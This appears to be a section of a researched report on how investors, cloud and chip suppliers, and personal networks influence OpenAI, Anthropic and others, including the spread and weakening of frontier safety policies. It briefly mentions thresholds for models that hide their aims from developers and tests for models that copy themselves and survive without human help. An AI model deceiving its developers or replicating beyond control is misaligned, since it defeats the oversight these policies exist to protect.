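Start-ups resemble AI companies more than airlines do, because investors in start-ups often know the founders and help to run the company. *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth* (Eldar and Grennan, 2024) uses a change in state laws to study how sharing investors affects start-ups' growth. Directors who learn of a business opportunity normally have to offer it to the company, which makes it risky to serve two start-ups in the same industry. Beginning with Delaware in 2000, several states let companies waive this duty.

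After the laws changed, venture capital firms invested in more start-ups within the same industry, and their partners joined more of those start-ups' boards. The start-ups raised more money, failed less often and were more likely to end in a successful sale or listing. Eldar and Grennan attribute this mainly to directors who sat on several boards and could pass on what they had learned. Their finding supports the idea that shared investors spread knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that these investors would slow any company down.

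Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) studied start-ups that develop drugs in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*. When one start-up made progress, venture capital firms that had also invested in a competitor working on something similar tended to hold back the competitor's projects and give it less money. They did so to avoid paying twice for the same result. An AI investor with the same motive would stop funding the company that is behind and would not slow the leader.

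### Fund managers and carbon emissions

The most encouraging evidence for self-restraint comes from climate policy. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro, Kadach and Ormazabal, 2021) examines the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The managers focused their private talks on large, high-emission companies in which they owned significant stakes. Companies in which the three owned more stock later emitted less carbon, and this link grew stronger as the managers publicly committed to environmental goals.

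Cutting emissions and delaying a dangerous model both cost a company money and mostly benefit others. But the study can't rule out other causes. The three managers didn't choose their stakes at random, and companies with more institutional shareholders may also face more pressure from regulators, customers and the press. A company can also lower its own emissions by selling a dirty power plant to someone who keeps running it.

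In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued all three managers over this work, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to push down production and raise prices. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in August 2025. The states' argument would apply just as well to an investor who urged several AI companies to release fewer models. An investor would run less legal risk by asking each company separately for better security or more testing, which need not reduce what any of them sells.

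### What AI investors have said about safety

Some investors in AI companies have strong, conflicting public views on how fast the technology should move. Of the investors discussed here, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, is the clearest example of a shared owner who favours speed. He wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI would cause deaths by delaying cures and other benefits.

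Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, is a small investor in Anthropic. In September 2026 he attacked Anthropic and OpenAI for what he described as efforts to fund groups that want stricter AI rules, according to *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026). He argued that such rules could help a few leading companies entrench their power. That month, Altman, Amodei and Musk had all called for leading developers to slow down.

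Lonsdale criticized what the companies ask of governments. He did not demand that Anthropic release its models sooner, and he said that "safety is a real thing". He praised Amodei and said he was proud of the investment. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed its policy to please him, and his stake is too small for him to force a change. His interests also extended beyond Anthropic, since he had been among the investors named in Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI in February 2025.

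Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as an observer on its board. In early 2025, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he told the New York Times that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that every leading developer should slow down. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes the Times story at length.

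Moskovitz had access that most shared investors lack, but by his own account the company still moved too fast. He may have slowed it a little in private, but he has not described any decision that he changed. He donated to OpenAI but did not invest in it, so he isn't an example of common ownership. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a closer example. He invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading developer paused.

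The investors who have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic have left much less of a public record on safety. Sequoia, Coatue and Altimeter may have raised it in private, but no message, vote or condition of investment has become public in which any of them asked either company to delay a model or demanded an earlier release. OpenAI's investors did press its board in November 2023, but they wanted it to reinstate Altman as chief executive, not to change a release date.

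Shared investors have at least accepted arrangements that limit their own power. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders in September 2026 to approve the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote. The founders had that power by the time of the share sale. Their investors' acceptance may reflect confidence in the founders more than concern about safety. Investors who expected to make a lot of money from the sale also had little reason to delay it.

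### Shareholders since the share sale

Anthropic's listing gave the public its first chance to pressure the company as shareholders. Before the listing, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, published a letter urging caution about the offering. The group had little leverage because demand for the shares was enormous.

Shareholders will find it difficult to enforce Anthropic's promises. To sue over the trust agreement, an investor or group must have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a full year and must keep that much until the lawsuit ends, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Someone who first bought shares in November 2026 therefore couldn't sue on these terms until November 2027. Shareholders keep other legal remedies, but Anthropic has also left itself wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to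 society, according to experts in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026). A court would have trouble finding that the company had broken such a flexible promise.

Management holds most of the power to delay a model. Under Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for a model to go ahead. Sharma points out that the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Shareholders have no part in either procedure, but they can ask whether the company could afford a delay. Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch.

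On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened. The rise ran counter to the argument, often made by executives, that shareholders would punish a company for holding back.

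A single morning's share price can't show that investors value caution. Some buyers may have been responding to weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Others may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful. Amodei also called for rules that would slow competitors too, which could protect Anthropic's lead. The delay is only six weeks, and Anthropic keeps selling its existing models in the meantime, so a delay that wiped out a quarter's growth would be a harder test.

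No shareholder is known to have asked for the delay, and by early December none was known to have filed a lawsuit or a formal proposal about the company's pace. Shareholders at older technology companies have made proposals on related subjects. At Microsoft, where each share has one vote, a proposal for only a report on misinformation produced by AI still failed at the December 2023 annual meeting, with about 21 percent of the votes in favor.

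Anthropic's shareholders will probably change over the next few years. Venture capital firms usually sell after a company lists, and index funds buy its shares once it joins the indexes they follow. BlackRock and Vanguard would then own stakes in Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. They would also own stakes in the banks, insurers and power companies that a serious AI accident could damage, so they would have more reason to care about safety than the venture firms they replaced. However, the founders would still outvote them.

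## The rights of cloud and chip companies that invest

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic's stock but have no say in ordinary shareholder votes. They also rent Anthropic much of the computing power it uses to train and run its models. Investors like these, which sell to, buy from or compete with the companies they fund, are called strategic investors. A contract can give them influence that their shares don't. For example, it may let them see a developer's revenue every week or stop the developer from renting computers elsewhere.

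Most of what outsiders know about such contracts comes from two official inquiries. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. FTC staff described the partnerships in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, opened an investigation in December 2023 and explained its decision in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

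Both agencies blacked out trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which company an FTC finding describes. Both were investigating competition, not whether a supplier had made a developer more or less careful.

### Computing power

By January 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Much of this money was due to go back to the investors. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, more than Google had invested.

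The FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which then spends the $4 billion on computing that costs the cloud company $2.5 billion to provide. The cloud company has paid $2.5 billion for $4 billion worth of shares. If the developer fails, the cloud company still has the machines. One cloud company wrote internally that it could resell the machines or use them itself.

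A supplier can withhold chips, discounts or permission to rent from another supplier. Switching clouds is slow even when the contract allows it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google also design chips that customers can use only on those companies' clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips would have to rewrite some of its software to switch.

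The supplier also learns what a developer plans to build, because the developer must order computing capacity long before using it. One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the industry's future needs. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in the agency's announcement that such deals could lock developers in, deprive start-ups of what they need and reveal sensitive information.

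### Licences and shared engineers

A licence gives the investor the right to use a developer's technology, and an exclusive licence also stops the investor's competitors from using it. The FTC staff found that the partnerships gave cloud companies access to model designs, training methods and ways of testing models. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. Another planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. At least one partnership also let employees work inside the other company, an arrangement that one company called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

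This access could also spread safety methods. An engineer who learns how a partner trains a model may also learn how the partner tests it for dangerous abilities. But the public findings describe only commercial and technical uses of the access.

A licence can also weaken a developer's power to halt work on its technology. In November 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared. Microsoft might therefore have continued even if OpenAI had paused for safety. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, Microsoft's rights covered models that OpenAI built only for internal use. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement whether Microsoft could release a model that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had halted.

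### Advance notice and equal treatment

At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. An investor that hears about a launch beforehand can object in time to change it. FTC staff report that companies used these rights to varying degrees. At least one cloud company also received its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, from which it could see how much a delayed product was costing.

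Another contract affected releases more directly by effectively barring a developer from offering a new model through its own service before the partner's cloud had it. A developer that wanted to try a risky model on its own service, where it could watch for misuse and shut the model off quickly, would have to give it to the cloud company's customers at the same time. But the rule could also slow a release if the cloud company wasn't ready.

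### Observer seats at OpenAI

Agreements signed in 2019 and 2021 gave Microsoft the right to appoint a voting director to OpenAI's nonprofit board. Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 agreement dropped it. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had no director on it and received less than an hour's notice.

Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, held by Deannah Templeton, and gave it up in July 2024. It continued to receive information from OpenAI afterwards. OpenAI also promised regular meetings with its partners and investors to share progress and "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security".

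Microsoft therefore lost less than the word "observer" might suggest, but it learns less from the meetings than an observer would from hearing directors disagree, because OpenAI decides what to present at a meeting it hosts.

Apple nearly had an observer on OpenAI's board too. Bloomberg reported in early July 2024 that Phil Schiller, the head of Apple's App Store, would take the role after the two companies agreed to put ChatGPT on iPhones. About a week later, as Microsoft gave up its own observer seat, the Financial Times reported that Apple would not take one. Schiller would have sat in on meetings alongside Microsoft, one of Apple's oldest competitors.

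### First refusal and revenue sharing

A right of first refusal lets a supplier take a deal before anyone else can. From January 2025, OpenAI had to give Microsoft the first chance to supply any new computing capacity it needed, and could buy elsewhere only what Microsoft didn't supply. Microsoft therefore learned how much OpenAI wanted to grow, even when Microsoft turned the work down. Microsoft lost this right in October 2025, when OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

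The October agreement left Microsoft with about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake then worth about $135 billion. The companies changed their terms again in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), but Microsoft kept its stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Several of the terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence.

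| Microsoft's right | January 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply OpenAI's computing power | Exclusive | Not exclusive, but OpenAI buys another $250 billion of services | Remains the primary cloud partner |
| To offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI | Products ship first on Azure, but any cloud may offer them |
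| To use OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, except for AGI | Exclusive until AGI, with rights to models and products until 2032 | Non-exclusive until 2032 |
| To receive a share of OpenAI's revenue | Yes | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). If a delayed model cost OpenAI $5 billion in sales, Microsoft would normally lose $1 billion. But the total payments are capped, and if they would reach the cap before 2030 even with the delay, Microsoft would receive the same amount, only later. The companies haven't published the cap, so outsiders can't tell how much Microsoft would lose from a delay.

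The October terms gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, because the revenue share ended once the panel verified AGI. On revenue of $50 billion a year, for example, reaching AGI a year sooner could have saved OpenAI $10 billion. The April amendment removed that incentive by making the payments independent of technical progress.

### The British decision

UK merger law has three levels of control. A company with "material influence" can affect another's policy, one with "de facto control" can determine that policy in practice, and one with a controlling interest has the formal power to determine it. The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

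In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not control. The evidence included regular contact between senior managers, Microsoft's position as the largest investor, and its hold over computing power. That hold had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds. In early 2023, for instance, OpenAI and Microsoft discussed whether OpenAI might collaborate with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. The public text of the decision doesn't establish that Microsoft blocked it.

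The evidence that Microsoft did not control OpenAI was that OpenAI had found other investors, obtained a $4.4 billion credit line and won the right to use other suppliers. It had also sold products that competed with Microsoft's, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, which was released in August 2023 and aimed at Microsoft's corporate customers. Microsoft supplied this example, and it had an interest in showing that OpenAI was independent.

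Both companies' accounts suited their interests. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, but the time limit for reviewing that change had passed, so the admission did it little harm. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs, whose names the CMA redacted. The two companies were changing their computing arrangements around then, which gave OpenAI a reason to emphasise its dependence.

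OpenAI claimed that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. The CMA found that OpenAI chose its own models and research, which supports the first part of that claim. The CMA's published decision gives no example of Microsoft changing how much OpenAI spent on safety.

Other authorities have struggled to fit such deals into merger law. In *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, Vaithyanathan (2026) counts eight deals that authorities in four jurisdictions had reviewed since late 2023, nearly all of which fell outside that law. Vaithyanathan argues that small stakes and supply contracts can add up to a great deal of power even if no single deal amounts to control. A broader test would catch more of that power, but Vaithyanathan concedes that it would also catch ordinary investments.

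### Suppliers that back several developers

In the partnerships the FTC studied, each developer's main backers competed with the other's. By late 2026, the two groups of backers overlapped. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a publication that covers Microsoft, reports that in February 2026 Amazon announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would use large amounts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but didn't sue.

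| Supplier | Ties to OpenAI | Ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Owns about 27 percent and supplies cloud computing | Bought shares in November 2026 |
| Amazon | Announced a $50 billion investment and supplies chips and cloud services | Owns about 14.6 percent and supplies chips and cloud services |
| Google | Supplies cloud computing | Owns about 13.4 percent and supplies cloud computing |
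| Nvidia | Bought a stake in October 2024 | Bought shares in November 2026 |

Google also owns all of Google DeepMind, so it both competes with Anthropic and profits from Anthropic's growth. Amazon and Microsoft develop models too.

Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners bought $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock when it went public. Zinner points out that they had already promised part of this money. Google paid about $10 billion, which reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from it by the same amount. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and it paid half of that at once. Anthropic no longer has to meet any conditions for the money already paid, but AMD's remaining $2.5 billion still depends on the rollout of its chips.

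A supplier with stakes in competitors may have different interests from an ordinary shared investor. Take again a company A that spends $10 billion on chips to win $12 billion from company B. A fund that owns 10 percent of each gains $200 million on A and loses $1.2 billion on B, for a net loss of $1 billion. A chip maker with the same stakes loses the same amount as a shareholder. But if half the price of its chips is profit, it also earns $5 billion from the sale, so it should welcome the spending that the fund would oppose.

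This reasoning is weaker when chips are scarce. In a 2023 internal document that the FTC staff quote, one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed computing power. A supplier in that position loses little if one developer slows down, because it can rent the unused machines to someone else, but it would lose much more if all developers slowed down.

### Do these investors speed companies up?

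Large computing commitments put pressure on a developer even if the supplier never asks for anything. In 2023 Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. By September 2026, according to Zinner, Anthropic had contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. That averages about $8 billion every six weeks. Anthropic can use the computers to serve existing customers while it delays a new model, but it needs rising sales to pay the later bills.

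Suppliers have also come to depend on developers. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Corden (2026) describes an estimate in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* that OpenAI accounts for about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. This dependence gives Microsoft a strong interest in OpenAI's growth and would make a threat to cut OpenAI off hard to believe.

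The best evidence that a supplier pushed for speed comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft released a Bing chatbot based on GPT-4 in February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released the model itself. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush, because the chatbot needed more training to reduce false and strange answers.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had also tested an early version of the model in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The board could have let either company slow the other down, but Microsoft didn't use it for this test.

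In disputes over computing power, OpenAI wanted to expand faster than Microsoft did. FTC staff cite an October 2024 report in The Information that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. After Microsoft loosened its exclusive rights, OpenAI joined the Stargate project, which planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres. Microsoft's hold over OpenAI had limited OpenAI's growth, apparently because Microsoft lacked capacity rather than because it was concerned about safety.

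OpenAI's other known refusals to act in Microsoft's interests also helped OpenAI grow, by bringing in new investors, suppliers and customers. They show that a developer can resist its largest backer, but not that it would do so to hold back a model.

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is a better test. It announced the delay ten days after the suppliers' share purchase closed, despite the bills it owed them. The share sale probably made the delay easier. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public and private sales, enough to pay the year's $70.7 billion in commitments and have about $46 billion left. A developer with the same bills and less cash would find it harder to delay training.

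Neither inquiry describes a supplier asking a developer to delay a model for safety. The FTC asked the companies about their influence over product launches, but its staff blacked out what one cloud company had the right to advise on. The FTC's evidence from the companies also ends in September 2024, before OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft, Amazon's plan to invest in OpenAI and the suppliers' purchase of Anthropic shares.

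## Charitable funders, moving staff and the spread of safety policies

Cloud and chip companies invest in AI developers to win them as customers. A smaller group of backers funded OpenAI and Anthropic because they feared what advanced AI might do and wanted some say in how companies built it. Many of them knew one another through effective altruism. People in the same circle also developed the idea of a frontier safety policy. The history of that idea is the best available test of whether personal ties can spread promises that are burdensome to keep.

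### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 OpenAI accepted a three-year, $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna do most of their giving. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director oversaw work on safety and governance.

Critics point out that Karnofsky was close to OpenAI's researchers, which Open Philanthropy disclosed when it announced the grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. He was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he later married. These relationships came before the grant, so the board seat may have resulted from views the group already shared.

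The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that if Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted a safety funder's public approval. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It looked small next to the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced, but most of the pledged money never arrived. OpenAI later put its total donations at about $130 million, so this grant supplied nearly a quarter of them. That weakens the argument about approval but strengthens a different complaint, that people worried about AI paid for a good part of OpenAI's early work.

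Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife co-founded Anthropic. While he was a director, OpenAI set up its commercial arm, took $1 billion from Microsoft and began selling access to its models. If he objected to any of this, he did not stop it, though he may have won smaller arguments about safety that never became public. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021 and voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

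### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until the end of 2020. He and the other six founders of Anthropic had all worked at or with OpenAI, and several had helped build GPT-3, its most capable language model at the time. The group brought more to Anthropic than most directors could bring from one company to another, including methods for training very large models and worries about those models.

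According to Anthropic's announcements, Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million round in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million round in April 2022. About $500 million of that came from FTX, which collapsed seven months later. FTX's bankruptcy filings put its stake in Anthropic at just under 8 percent in early 2024, and the administrators sold it that year for about $1.3 billion. FTX probably gave Anthropic very little advice, since it never had a director on Anthropic's board and failed before Anthropic had released a product.

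Open Philanthropy did not invest in Anthropic, but Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024. Another employee of the charity had earlier sat on OpenAI's board. The two colleagues could have exchanged information about both companies, but a database of directors would show no shared person, and a database of investors would leave the charity out.

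Researchers kept moving between companies after 2021. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, accused the company of putting products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic within weeks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, also left for Anthropic that August and stayed about six months. Moves like Leike's can make the new employer more careful and the old one less so, because the old one has fewer people left to object to a risky release. The number of cautious researchers in the industry as a whole stays the same.

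### Who drafted the safety policy

ARC Evals was the part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities. It later became a separate nonprofit called METR. On September 26, 2023, it set out the idea in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A good policy would cover five things:

- the dangerous abilities that would make it unsafe to go on (limits)
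- the safeguards a company relies on until then (protections)
- the tests that would give early warning (evaluation)
- what the company does if a model passes a limit before better safeguards are ready, including a pause (response)
- how outsiders and staff can check that it keeps its word (accountability)

Suppose a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer should not use the model, even internally, unless it could stop users from getting that help. It should also build no more models with that ability until it could protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. For abilities that might lead to human extinction, a policy might require an indefinite pause.

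METR credited Christiano with much of the content and design, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. Karnofsky also helped pitch the idea to companies. By then, Karnofsky had served on OpenAI's board and was married to Anthropic's president. Christiano had worked with the Amodeis at OpenAI and became an Anthropic trustee that year.

Anthropic's first policy took effect on September 19, a week before ARC Evals published its description, so Anthropic can't have copied the published version. ARC Evals wrote that it had been consulting with several parties. This is the clearest case in the AI industry of a safety practice reaching a company through people who knew each other. But people outside that circle were also discussing the idea. ARC Evals pointed readers to a speech on responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, the UK's technology secretary, and to a press release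 from a Californian state senator.

### Twelve companies in eighteen months

| Date | Who published a policy | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | ARC Evals describes the idea a week later |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | The UK had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its November summit |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The Seoul summit opens four days later |
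| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic | Signatories at Seoul have promised to publish by the next summit |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) | The next summit opens in Paris on February 10 |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia | |

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced on May 21, 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, required each company to publish a safety framework by the summit in France. It also included most of what ARC Evals had proposed, including thresholds for intolerable risk, safeguards to keep risk below them, and a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the safeguards could not do so. Four more companies joined later.

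Anthropic and OpenAI had the closest ties to the people who drafted the idea, and they published first and second. If the twelve companies had published in random order, those two would have taken the first two places only one time in 66. But they also trained some of the most capable models in the world, so they had more reason than Naver or Cohere to plan for dangerous ones, which would explain the order equally well.

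Other kinds of ties seem to have made little difference. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, ran a joint safety board with it and had a board observer there for eight months. Microsoft published its own safety policy 14 months after OpenAI did, in the same month as Cohere and G42. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, published its policy 17 months after Anthropic did. Inflection, which Reid Hoffman connected to Microsoft and allegedly to OpenAI, signed the safety commitments at Seoul but had published no policy by December 2025, although by then Microsoft had hired away most of its staff.

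The deadline explains more, since three companies published safety policies in the eight months before Seoul and six did so in February 2025 alone. It also led companies far outside the Californian network to publish, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi. Like the court ruling that made poison pills lawful, the deadline applied to all the companies at once, whether or not they shared a director, but some did not meet it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories that failed to publish a framework, including all three Chinese ones. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates among those that had not published one.

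The network may still be partly responsible for the deadline, since governments were asking for something its members had drafted. METR also gives companies example drafts and private advice. An adviser who helps several rivals write their policies can spread a practice much as the lawyers who sold poison pills did, and a map of directors or shareholders would not show this influence.

### What companies copied and what they left out

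Anthropic's first policy tied safeguards to levels of ability. OpenAI kept the basic idea but graded each model's risk from low to critical after taking its safeguards into account. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which allowed the company to release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, and to continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind set what it called Critical Capability Levels, and by early 2025 it had added one for models that hide their aims from their developers.

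Later adopters made more changes. Cohere concentrated on harms to its business customers, such as malware and illegal discrimination. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that adds nothing to what criminals can already get elsewhere may pass. In its December 2025 edition, METR found safeguards on released models in all twelve policies, but thresholds for dangerous abilities in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight, up from seven in March. METR added Nvidia to that last group although its index records no revision of Nvidia's policy, so such counts depend partly on how someone interprets vague wording.

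The policies' treatment of autonomous replication shows that the idea came from ARC Evals. ARC Evals specialised in testing whether a model could acquire money and computers, copy itself and survive without human help. Its 2023 description of the idea used this ability as one of two main examples, and Anthropic's first policy made it a threshold for stricter safeguards. The companies later kept the general scheme but largely dropped this part, the one most closely tied to ARC Evals. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of stricter safeguards, but would no longer trigger them automatically. Anthropic said that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for stricter safeguards. OpenAI moved the same ability to a list of research topics in April 2025. By December 2025, Magic was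 the only one of the twelve companies that METR listed as covering autonomous replication by name.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54 percent. If good practices spread easily between these companies, the highest scores should have been closer to 54 percent.

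The gap was widest in governance, where copying would have been simplest. Ten companies had reasonably clear procedures for deciding whether to release a model, but only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for the policy, and only Anthropic had a clear oversight body besides its board. OpenAI had a strong internal advisory group, which most others lacked. A company would rather copy a procedure, which leaves the chief executive in charge, than give an officer or outside body real authority to overrule him. But Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

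### How the promises loosened

A company that holds back alone may lose to a less careful one. ARC Evals recognized this problem from the start and suggested an exception, which companies later widened.

| Date | Document | When a company could relax its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | ARC Evals' description | Rivals create unacceptable risk and the company has tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation |
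| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's second version | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's second version | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's third version | Most of the stronger safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |

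*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how Anthropic's clause, which was in a footnote, changed over two and a half years. Its trigger went from a looming catastrophe to ordinary competition.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attached four conditions to its clause. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still focused on this clause. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the framework lets OpenAI's chief executive release models with even more dangerous abilities, especially if other developers have done so.

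OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's broader one, which came six months earlier. OpenAI might have taken the idea from Anthropic, but nobody needed to pass it on privately, because both texts were public, and so was the 2023 description that first suggested an exception.

Anthropic's revision of February 24, 2026, went furthest. It removed language describing the company's policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but it turned security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models into a recommendation for the industry.

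Anthropic (2026) also justified the change by saying that tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had become less interested in safety, and that a single company could not meet the highest security standards without help. In exchange it promised a public list of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably because they thought the goals and reports would make the company more transparent. They worried less about the lost pledge than they might have, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

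Anthropic has made three new promises that depend on what rivals do. If it is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. If a single rival finds a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

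The word "every" weakens the second promise, because Anthropic is released from it if even one such competitor can't make a strong case for safety. If there are four such competitors, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to make that case, all four will manage it only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Stelling and colleagues warn of the same problem across the industry, since several companies measure their own risk against what competitors have already released. Standards could then fall across the industry without any company deciding to lower them.

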